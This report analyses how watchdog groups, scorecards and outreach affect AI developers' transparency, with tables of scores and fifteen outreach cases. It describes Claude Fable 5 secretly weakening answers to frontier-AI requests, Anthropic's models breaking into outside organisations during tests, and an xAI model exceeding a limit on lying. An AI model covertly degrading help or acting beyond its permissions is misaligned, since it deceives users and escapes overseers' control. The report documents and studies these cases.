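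The groups denied receiving any money from Musk and said the subpoenas had harmed them. Johnston said insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about its subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. He suggested that making a group uninsurable was another way to limit its speech, whatever OpenAI had intended. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the foundation received its subpoena after leading the petition to the attorney general. Some of the groups believed OpenAI was trying to slow or block their legal efforts. Some OpenAI employees also questioned the tactic publicly.

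A demand for communications with former employees can also discourage future sources. Much of The OpenAI Files relies on what former employees said, and potential sources now have to consider that the developer's lawyers might ask for their messages to a watchdog group. A group can lower the risk by keeping fewer records, but then it has less evidence if the developer disputes its findings.

It is unclear whether any court ruled on the subpoenas to the nonprofits or whether OpenAI obtained the documents it wanted. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the month most of the criticism appeared. Even if no group had to hand over documents, each needed legal advice to reply. A few weeks of a lawyer's time could use up much of the budget of a group as small as the Midas Project.

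### How far to trust a watchdog group

A group with one employee has nobody else on staff to check a finding before publication, and its work stops when that person is ill or answering a subpoena. A small group may also depend on one or two donors. The Midas Project's largest grant in 2024 was more than it spent in the second half of that year. A donor that large can influence a group without giving instructions, because the group can usually guess what the donor would dislike. The Midas Project refuses money from the companies it monitors, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not the one created by relying on a large donor.

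A watchdog group that needs attention risks overclaiming. In the announcement of The OpenAI Files, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project claimed that the research showed OpenAI's chief executive had "refused to invest in product safety". By then OpenAI had published long system cards describing tests it had paid for. It would have been easier to defend the narrower claim that the company had invested too little in safety or had put launches first.

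PauseAI overstated Google's promise in one of its invitations to the London protest. *The Google DeepMind Protest*, the version on an events website, states that Google pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". Google and the other Seoul signatories agreed only to consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". The version on PauseAI's own website has the correct, weaker wording. If PauseAI softened the text after people had read it, it did so without a note, and watchdog groups criticise developers for the same practice.

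The letter to Hassabis also has the correct wording, but its signatories complain that the model card appeared "a month later", when it took 22 days. PauseAI's protest page dates Google's commitment to a G7 code of conduct to 2025 instead of 2023. Reporters also got a date wrong, as both TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, put the Seoul summit in February 2024 instead of May. None of this changes the case against Google, but a press office can use such errors to avoid the main question.

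PauseAI's legal argument is easier to challenge. PauseAI concedes that Google broke only "the spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, but claims that Google "explicitly violated" the promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessments. The Seoul text sets no deadline for that explanation and doesn't require a separate one for each model, so Google could argue that a general description was enough. That would still be a poor excuse for ignoring a direct question from reporters. Nolan and Kahn were probably right to write that Google was "potentially" in violation.

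Corrections are the best sign that a group takes accuracy seriously. ConductAtlas withdrew its mistaken GPT-5 record and explained the cause, and Obsolete added Anthropic's marked-up PDF to its article on the ASL-4 promise. Each correction weakened the original finding, so readers can trust the remaining claims more. A group that has never published a correction may be unusually careful, or it may have nobody checking its work.

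Developers sometimes object that their critics have a wider agenda. PauseAI openly has one. Its ultimate goal is a moratorium on frontier AI development, and it writes that it wants to hold Google to its promises partly to help pass future AI regulation. With that goal, it might well have found fault with any model card Google published. Its motives are a good reason to check which cases it picks and how it reads an ambiguous promise, but they don't affect whether Google published a card on 25 March.

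OpenAI suspected hidden funding, which readers can't check. A watchdog group can address that suspicion in advance by publishing its donors' names and the size of their grants. Some donors would object, particularly after OpenAI asked for their names in court papers, and a small group might lose money it badly needs. But the group would be practicing the openness it asks of developers, and a company that wondered whether Musk was paying for the criticism could look it up.

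## Do public scorecards make developers more transparent?

A public scorecard grades developers on the same questions and publishes the results side by side. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to create "reputational pressure", on the theory that companies will improve to avoid ranking below a rival. Scorecards have led some companies to publish things they had kept private, but it is much less clear that they have made the industry more open. On the longest-running scorecard of AI transparency, the average score fell in 2025, and half of the companies that had reported to its researchers the year before did not report again.

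### How documents become a number

A scorer first chooses indicators, which in the simplest version are yes-or-no questions. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, they split the promise to research societal risks into four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

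The scorer then decides what evidence to accept. Wang and colleagues accepted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored each company on each indicator, giving a 1 if they found a document showing that the company had kept that part of the promise and a 0 if they didn't. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, partly because the commitments are vague, and resolved the disagreements with the rest of the group.

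A score of 0 can mean that the company did nothing, that it did the work without publishing it, or that the scorers missed the page. Scorers often miss information. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) searched for evidence on six companies and had an AI agent do the same search. On average, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 of the 100 indicators and less on 8. Many scorers therefore send each company its draft score and let it reply. This corrects mistakes, but it also helps companies whose staff have time to argue.

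The last step is to combine the answers, which requires weights. Suppose a scorer marks two invented developers out of 100 on testing and on disclosure:

| | Testing | Disclosure | Total with equal weights | Total if testing counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 68 |
| Developer B | 50 | 80 | 65 | 59 |

B scores higher when all weights are equal, and A scores higher when testing is given more weight, even though neither has changed anything. A scorer who adds up points is also choosing weights, because topics with more indicators count for more. Wang and colleagues use seven indicators for public reporting and two for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much.

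### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can be built on. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no indicators with equal weight. In 2025, 34 covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. 30 covered the model itself, including its risks, and 36 covered how people use it and what happens afterwards.

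| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the evidence | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest score so far. The lowest is Amazon's 12 in 2023, and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14 in 2025. For the 2025 edition, the researchers contacted 23 companies, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

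The total score can mislead anyone who mainly wants to know about safety. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and OpenAI scored 35. But on the ten indicators about a model's risks and the safeguards built into it, OpenAI earned seven points and Writer four. Writer's higher total comes largely from describing its data, computing and customers.

It is also hard to tell how much the industry changed between editions. The average score rose by 21 points from 2023 to 2024 on the same 100 indicators, but in 2024 the companies wrote their own reports and could add information that the researchers could not have found. For the 2025 edition, the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some requirements became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it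 specifically trained the model for.

The list of companies also changed, and the four that were new in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) pulled the overall average down with an average score of about 22. Nine companies appear in both of the last two editions. Seven of them scored lower, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18. IBM and Writer scored higher. Wan and colleagues give exact figures for eight of the nine, whose scores fell by an average of just under 6 points, about a third of the 17-point drop in the overall average. That smaller fall reflects new questions as well as changes in the companies' behaviour. Mistral also stopped writing its own report, which probably lowered its score.

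The best evidence of a real decline in transparency is when a company answers a question one year and not the next. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (roughly, pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. In 2025, neither company disclosed the same information about its newer model. Examples like these show that some developers became more secretive, but not how many.

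### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers safety practices more broadly and relies on expert judgement instead of a count of points. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and gave it to a panel of seven experts. Each panelist graded companies in the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each of six domains, then averaged the domain grades. It warns that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

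The table compares these grades with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous summer. Both use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 0.88 (D-) |
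| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) |

Most scores rose slightly, but xAI's fell by almost half. The rises are too small to mean much, since the institute has added indicators on military use and safety incidents and brought in a new panelist. Small gaps between companies mean even less. Alibaba matches Z.ai's letter grades in five domains and beats its grade in the sixth, yet Z.ai ranks a hundredth of a point higher, presumably because of rounding.

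The institute chose its panelists partly for having no conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI in 2025. She may well grade OpenAI fairly, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether hers differ from the others'. Wan and colleagues handle possible conflicts better by listing each researcher's ties to AI companies, including those of one who joined Google in October 2025.

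The Future of Life Institute publishes companies' answers to its survey in full. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and five of eight answered that December. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release (Cumming, 2025), called this "a win for transparency". Five of nine answered in 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had joined the respondents since the summer of 2025, but for the first time since the index began, xAI didn't reply.

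### Scoring promises

SaferAI grades what companies write in their safety frameworks. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reports that in October 2024 it rated six companies on a scale from 0 to 5 and gave xAI a 0. None reached the "strong" level, which requires more than 4, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*.

By July 2025, SaferAI was scoring companies in percentages on 65 criteria. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it and 100% if it has carried it out in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind did worse than in 2024, but the change of scale makes it hard to know how much of that was due to the companies themselves.

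*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks, found that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, three times the median. This makes it harder for a company with a low score to argue that SaferAI is asking for the impossible. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it grades frameworks, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

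In their study of the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53% across 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was 17%. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but this includes full marks for the half of the companies that didn't make models that produce audio or images.

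Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a score of zero in this study doesn't show that a company broke a commitment.

Companies can get very different results from these scorecards:

| Company | White House commitments | Transparency Index, 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | 35% | C+ |
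| Google | 77% | 41 | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | 22% | D+ |
| IBM | 53% | 95 | – | – |

Among the four largest developers compared here, Anthropic ranks first or second on every scorecard, and Meta ranks last or second to last. IBM is average on one scorecard and has the record high score on another. Both of IBM's scores are valid, because Wang and colleagues checked for evidence that companies had kept certain promises, while Wan and colleagues asked for many details that no company had promised to publish.

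### Does scoring cause disclosure?

The best evidence that public scorecards make developers more transparent is what companies told the scorers. For the 2024 Transparency Index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concludes that the index, together with other interventions, improves transparency. In 2025, after seeing their draft scores, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators on average, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. Some of that increase surely came from companies pointing researchers to published information they had missed.

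At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no disclosures from 11 of 16 companies about how they protected their model weights. A year later, 8 of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclosed how they prevented theft of their weights. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to new disclosures that companies made for the index. The two studies covered different lists of companies, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Wan and colleagues know which disclosures they received and when.

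Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. To check whether the gap arose because more open companies chose to write reports, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can meet only with material that is already public, such as released code or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6 and the others averaged 3.5, so the first group was more open to begin with, but not by nearly enough to explain a score twice as high. Writing the report probably brought out information, although six indicators are limited evidence.

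These gains depend on companies agreeing to take part, and the number that wrote reports fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. The gains also did not always last. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most transparent in 2023 and the least transparent in 2025, which suggests that embarrassment is not a strong motive.

Other forces may matter more than scorecards. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that leading developers are disclosing less. Copyright lawsuits give them a reason to hide where their data came from, and competition gives them a reason to hide how much computing power they use. Scorecards may have slowed this decline, but a falling average can't show that. The high scorers IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell to businesses, which may ask where the data came from before they sign a contract, and IBM uses trust as a selling point. These companies might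 have been almost as open if nobody had scored them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but see little benefit in a high one. If so, scorecards have a modest use in keeping large companies from falling too far behind, though they haven't worked on xAI.

A scorecard might also work indirectly, by giving campaigners information they can use to press companies, even if the companies ignore the scorecard. An older example is Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kogen, who reviewed the group's internal documents and interviewed people from companies and civil society organisations. She found that the group's 2018 index had helped social movements by giving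 them clear and newsworthy information.

### Raising a score without telling the public much

A company that knows a scorecard's criteria can write its documents to score well. SaferAI's method makes this fairly easy, since a company can score above 0% on many criteria by adding paragraphs to its framework. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers complained of a persistent gap between what companies publish about governance and what they do.

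Some points on the Transparency Index are also easy to earn. Several companies gained points in 2024 by clarifying that they hadn't used human labour to create training data. Since 2025, a company can earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have a figure, such as the energy used in training, and naming the supplier that does. This is fair to the company, which can't publish what it doesn't know, but the public still doesn't get the figure. IBM followed the format of the researchers' sample answers in nearly all of its own. This makes companies easier to compare, and there is no sign that IBM was dishonest, but it shows how closely a company can fit its disclosures to a scoring sheet.

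The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Companies can do both without changing any safety practice. Answering the survey at least produces information, but the endorsement indicator measures a policy position more than information sharing, because a company can oppose the ban and still be completely open about its models.

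A scorecard can also leave out an important kind of disclosure. All 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index earned the point for having a changelog, but that indicator is for changes to the model. None of the 100 indicators covers whether a developer records its edits to a system card or safety framework, so a company could get a perfect score and then change a danger threshold without telling anyone.

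### How to test the effect

The scorers could run a randomised experiment to test whether public scoring makes developers more transparent. They would write 200 indicators, publish and score 100 chosen at random, and keep the other 100 secret. They would check both groups at the same times, using the same kinds of evidence. In both groups, they would count only what companies publish in their own documents, because a disclosure made just for the scorers might never reach customers.

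Suppose companies initially disclose 40% of the scored items and 40% of the secret ones. A year later, they disclose 55% of the scored items and 50% of the secret ones. The general trend would then account for 10 percentage points of the rise in scored items, and scoring for the other 5. If disclosure of the secret items had instead fallen to 35%, companies might be shifting their effort to the scored items, and the rise in their scores would exaggerate how much more open they had become.

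The experiment will understate the effect of scoring if scoring makes a company more open about everything, because disclosure will then rise in both groups. Companies might also guess some of the secret indicators. A single decision by one company's lawyers can change dozens of answers at once, so with only about 15 companies, the result would be much less certain than the thousands of individual scores suggest.

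Researchers could run a cheaper test by scoring archived company documents from 2023 to 2025 on all 100 original indicators, including those since dropped from the index. If scoring encourages disclosure, disclosure should have fallen faster after 2024 on the dropped indicators than on the nine that stayed the same. But the indicators weren't dropped at random, and some may have become irrelevant to newer models, so the randomised version would be more reliable.

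## What has outreach to developers achieved?

After outsiders complained, developers have published missing reports, restored deleted text and, in a few cases, changed what they do. It is hard to show that the complaints caused these actions, because a developer may have been about to publish the document anyway.

### Fifteen cases

Developers respond to outreach in roughly six ways, from least to most useful: they give no reply, deny that anything is wrong, explain themselves or supply new information, publish or correct a document, change a procedure, or change their conduct (what their products do, or how they treat people). The order is approximate, since a good explanation can be more useful than a document with little detail.

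The earliest case in the table below concerns contracts that barred departing staff from criticising their employer. After these contracts drew public attention in May 2024, OpenAI dropped such terms from future contracts and released former employees from them, except where the obligation was mutual. Anthropic also removed them from its standard agreements. This account comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems inside AI companies.

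In a later complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had failed to keep its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026).

| Date | Developer and request | Response | Delay | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic: stop silencing former staff | Both dropped the terms | Unclear | Changed conduct |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: restore the White House commitments | Listed again by 28 August | Up to six months | Document |
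| 2 April 2025 | Google: publish the Gemini 2.5 Pro card | Published a short card | 14 days | Document |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic: explain the dropped ASL-4 promise | Pointed to a later policy | Same day | Explanation |
| July 2025 | xAI: publish a safety report on Grok 4 | Ignored reporters; card dated 20 August | Over a month after release | Document |
| 30 July 2025 | Anthropic: publish its whistleblowing policy | Published part of it by 18 December | About 20 weeks | Document |
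| 30 July 2025 | Google DeepMind and Meta: publish theirs | Neither had by late January 2026 | – | No reply |
| 29 August 2025 | Google: name its outside testers, among other demands | Denied a breach; named three testers | Same day | Explanation |
| 2025 | xAI: answer criticism of its limit on lying | None | – | No reply |
| Before 2026 | OpenAI: fix 13 weaknesses in its whistleblowing policy | Issued a longer policy on 12 January 2026 | Unclear | Changed procedure |
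| February 2026 | OpenAI: account for GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards | Called its own rule ambiguous | Unclear | Denial |
| February 2026 | Google: publish safety results for Deep Think | Corrected its first answer, then published | About a week | Document |
| After 7 April 2026 | Anthropic: explain the timing of its Mythos report | None in public | – | No reply |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic: stop secretly weakening Fable 5's answers | Made the safeguard visible | One to two days | Changed conduct |
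| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI: explain Astra's changed scores | Gave reasons and reversed some edits | About a day | Document |

In six of the fifteen cases, the developer published, corrected or restored a document. In one it changed a procedure, and in two it changed its conduct. Developers did not reply to three requests, and they answered one with a denial and two with an explanation. Two rows each cover two companies, so counting companies separately would add one case of changed conduct and one of no reply.

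The table includes only cases that somebody wrote about, so these figures don't mean that the next request has a 60% chance of bringing about a change. When a developer corrects an error after a polite email, neither side has much reason to publicise it, and when a developer ignores the email, the sender may give up. Nobody knows how many such successes and failures there are. The fastest changes, over Fable 5 and Astra, came in launch week, when the most people were watching the company.

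### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a passage on page 13 about requests for help with frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced language models. If software detected such a request, such as one for help building the infrastructure to train a large model, Fable 5 would deliberately weaken its answer without telling the user. When the software detected risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, it instead openly passed them to a less powerful model.

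*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, by steering the model's internal calculations, or by using a version with a small amount of extra training. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that the safeguard would avoid speeding up the people most willing to break those terms.

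Willison credited Jonathon Ready with highlighting the passage. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers, developers and policy experts objected on social media within hours of the release. The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and at least one of its former employees. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a tool for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy made it more plausible that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

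On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company said that, from that week, it would hand flagged requests to its Opus 4.8 model and notify the user every time. Anthropic corrected the system card on 11 June, two days after the release.

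Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Users can try different wordings against a visible safeguard until one gets through, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. The company warned that users might now see more false alarms, so some people doing harmless work may have received less help than under the original policy, although they would know it.

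Anthropic kept the restriction itself, and *Behold Mythos!* still lists building cutting-edge AI among the subjects that Fable 5's software flags. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Howard's complaint is also unresolved, because Anthropic did not agree to stop using its own models for frontier research.

Customers had little time to try the new version. According to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic suspended access to the model three days after the release to comply with American export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The suspension was unrelated to the argument about hidden safeguards.

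Outsiders won this change because Anthropic had told them about the safeguard. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company could secretly alter a model's answers for one political party, or even one person, and that this would be very hard for anyone else to detect. It calls for developers to pledge not to use such undisclosed interventions, which none had clearly done when the essay appeared. Anthropic changed one safeguard in response to its critics but did not promise never to hide another.

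A watchdog group with the same finding might not have got such a fast result. Many of the people complaining were Anthropic's users, who could take their work to a competitor. Anthropic had also confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch, so it may have been unusually anxious to avoid a long argument with its users.

### The campaign for whistleblowing policies

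A company's whistleblowing policy tells staff how to report wrongdoing or danger, who investigates, and how the company will protect them from retaliation. On 30 July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign for AI companies to publish these policies. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) names more than 30 backers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Transparency International, an anti-corruption group.

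AIWI's *AI Companies* compares OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. At the start, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. AIWI asked companies to publish their policies (Level 1) and also their results, such as how many reports they received and how many whistleblowers later left (Level 2). It argued that this would give away no trade secrets and that companies such as the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken already publish their policies.

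The campaign also matters to people who check safety documents, because an employee may be the only person who can see that a developer skipped a test it claims to have run. Most employees try to raise such problems inside the company first, but in AIWI's interviews, many current and former AI company staff didn't know or understand their employer's system for doing so.

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second company to publish a whistleblowing policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it hadn't published. AIWI praised Anthropic's promise to monitor whether it follows the new policy, but monitoring doesn't mean that Anthropic will publish the results.

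OpenAI replaced its three-page policy on raising concerns with a 13-page one in January 2026. By then AIWI had reviewed the old version and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) preliminarily concludes that OpenAI wholly or partly addressed eight of them. The company made its compliance team the coordinator of reports, created a separate category for AI safety concerns, and promised to acknowledge each report within two business days. AIWI still could not tell how independent the compliance team was from OpenAI's lawyers and executives, or whether an employee could enforce the promises in court.

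Two of the six companies had published a policy by the end of January 2026, and none had reached Level 2. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI hadn't published theirs, and neither had Mistral when AIWI last counted, in December. Google seems to think it has done enough. Asked for a link to a public policy in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) survey, Google gave its general code of conduct and mentioned several internal policies. Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders can't find, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

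AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*) that one company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, even though AIWI had offered to help the company. Koch declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Neither of the two companies that published seems to have credited the campaign. OpenAI's announcement (2026) doesn't mention AIWI, and OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in the November 2025 survey that it expected to share more about its policy soon. The campaign had been running for over three months by then, so the answer shows that Anthropic planned to publish but not when or why it decided to.

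SB 53, which also protects AI whistleblowers, is another possible cause. It took effect about two weeks after Anthropic published its policy and 11 days before OpenAI did, and OpenAI's new policy links to the state attorney general's whistleblowing page. AIWI described Anthropic as the first company to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal, which is generous given that the law was about to take effect. However, the legal requirements AIWI lists concern what a company must offer and tell its own staff, so they may explain why the companies worked on their policies better than why they made them public.

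The same doubt applies to many cases in the table. Google had already promised a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI might have finished its Grok 4 card in August even if reporters hadn't asked. Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish between these explanations.

Dated drafts would be the most direct evidence of what outreach achieved. AIWI has published its full feedback on OpenAI's old policy. If OpenAI also released the draft it was working on before the feedback arrived, readers could check which of the eight improvements were already there. If the draft contained six of them, AIWI could claim credit for at most two, and even those might have had another cause. The date of the original policy matters too. One AIWI page gives it as April 2024, before the row over silencing former staff, but the published file is marked October 2024. If the April date were right, the row couldn't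 have caused the publication.

Statements by staff are also useful evidence, though a company has reasons to slant them. It may prefer to say that it had always planned to publish a document, because admitting that complaints prompted it would encourage more of them. A former employee who worked on the document and has no stake in the company would be a better source. The Fable 5 case is unusually clear because Anthropic reversed a decision it had announced the day before and apologised for it, which a company would be unlikely to do if it had already planned the change.

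Outsiders could also compare developers that received outreach with developers that didn't. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, which aren't among the six companies in AIWI's comparison. Five of those six started without a public policy, and one of the five had published one by January. But this comparison is very weak, because Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese companies under different laws.

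A watchdog group could better measure the effect of its reports by running a test with small errors. If it found 20 in developers' documents, it could report 10 chosen at random and wait two months before reporting the rest. If developers had by then fixed six of the reported errors and one of the others, reporting would probably account for about five of the six fixes. The group shouldn't do this with serious safety problems, because it would delay reporting half of them.

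### A measured case from workplace safety

Economists have measured the effect of public criticism in other fields. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that inspects workplaces, began sending press releases to local news outlets and trade publications about employers whose fines reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to estimate the effect of the press releases.

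An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but in a region with the lower cutoff, only the first was likely to get a press release. Johnson compared what OSHA later found at other workplaces near each employer in the same industry. If those near employers just above the cutoff did better, the press release was the likely reason.

An OSHA press release led to 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The effect shrank with distance but extended up to 50 kilometres. Injuries also fell. By comparison, an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by about 48%. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement as one press release, because the release reached so many employers.

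These results are about employers that OSHA did not name. The table of fifteen cases lists only the responses of developers that somebody criticised. If Anthropic published a report on time because it saw what happened to Google, that would not appear in the table. Outreach could therefore be achieving more than the known cases suggest.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect from a nonprofit, though. OSHA had inspected the workplace, found violations and imposed a fine before it issued the press release, and other employers knew that it could inspect them next. A watchdog group can't inspect or fine a developer, and the developer can dispute the group's reading of a promise. There are also only about a dozen large AI developers, whereas a single OSHA press release could influence many workplaces.

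Publicity also worked better where someone could use it to put pressure on the company. Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release about it, according to Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. Johnson (2022) reports a much larger effect where unions were strong, and the American Economic Association reports no improvement where they were weak. Johnson's explanation is that bad publicity helps workers demand changes. Few AI researchers have a union, but they are expensive to replace, and a developer may worry that criticism will drive some of them to a rival.

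Baker's *Name and Shame* studied a government list with no fine behind it, which looks closer to a watchdog group's position. From 2011, the US Department of Education named the colleges whose prices had risen most, limited to the top 5% and to increases of at least $600. Baker compared colleges on either side of the 5% cutoff and found that being listed had no consistent effect on affordability or enrolment. This doesn't directly conflict with Johnson's result, because Baker measured the listed colleges while Johnson measured the neighbours of the named employers. Holding down tuition also costs a college money every year, while publishing a finished safety report costs a developer very little.

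### Does criticism discourage openness?

Critics rely on what they can find, so a developer that publishes more gives them more to criticize. Anthropic would probably have avoided the dispute over Fable 5's card if it had left out the passage about hidden safeguards. OpenAI itself made the admission about GPT-5.3-Codex that critics used against it, and xAI published the test result that showed it had broken its limit on lying. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude from these cases that the next document should be vaguer.

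Anthropic faced this problem again after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. In a follow-up letter, Members of Congress complained that the company was unwilling to give them information they had requested. They also criticised what it had told them, including that the first incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Both complaints may be fair, but the Members could make the second only because Anthropic had disclosed those details.

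So far there is little sign that the Fable 5 row made Anthropic publish less. Its system card for the model's successor, Fable 5.1, is also detailed and links to a redacted version of its August risk report. In the card, Anthropic still explains which cybersecurity requests the model's safeguards block and how those safeguards differ from Fable 5's. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy became four times as long after AIWI criticised it.

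Some evidence suggests that criticism has made developers less transparent. Two months after the argument over Deep Think, Google narrowed the clause that critics had relied on, and OpenAI and Meta have dropped down the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. But Google may have planned its edit before the dispute, and competition and lawsuits may explain OpenAI's and Meta's drop better than criticism does.

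Counting the awkward facts that a developer volunteers in successive system cards, such as failed tests, unfinished evaluations and safeguards that make the product worse, would be a better test of transparency than measuring the cards' length. A developer could leave one embarrassing paragraph out of a 300-page card. However, a fall in the count could mean that the models had improved, not that the developer had become less open.

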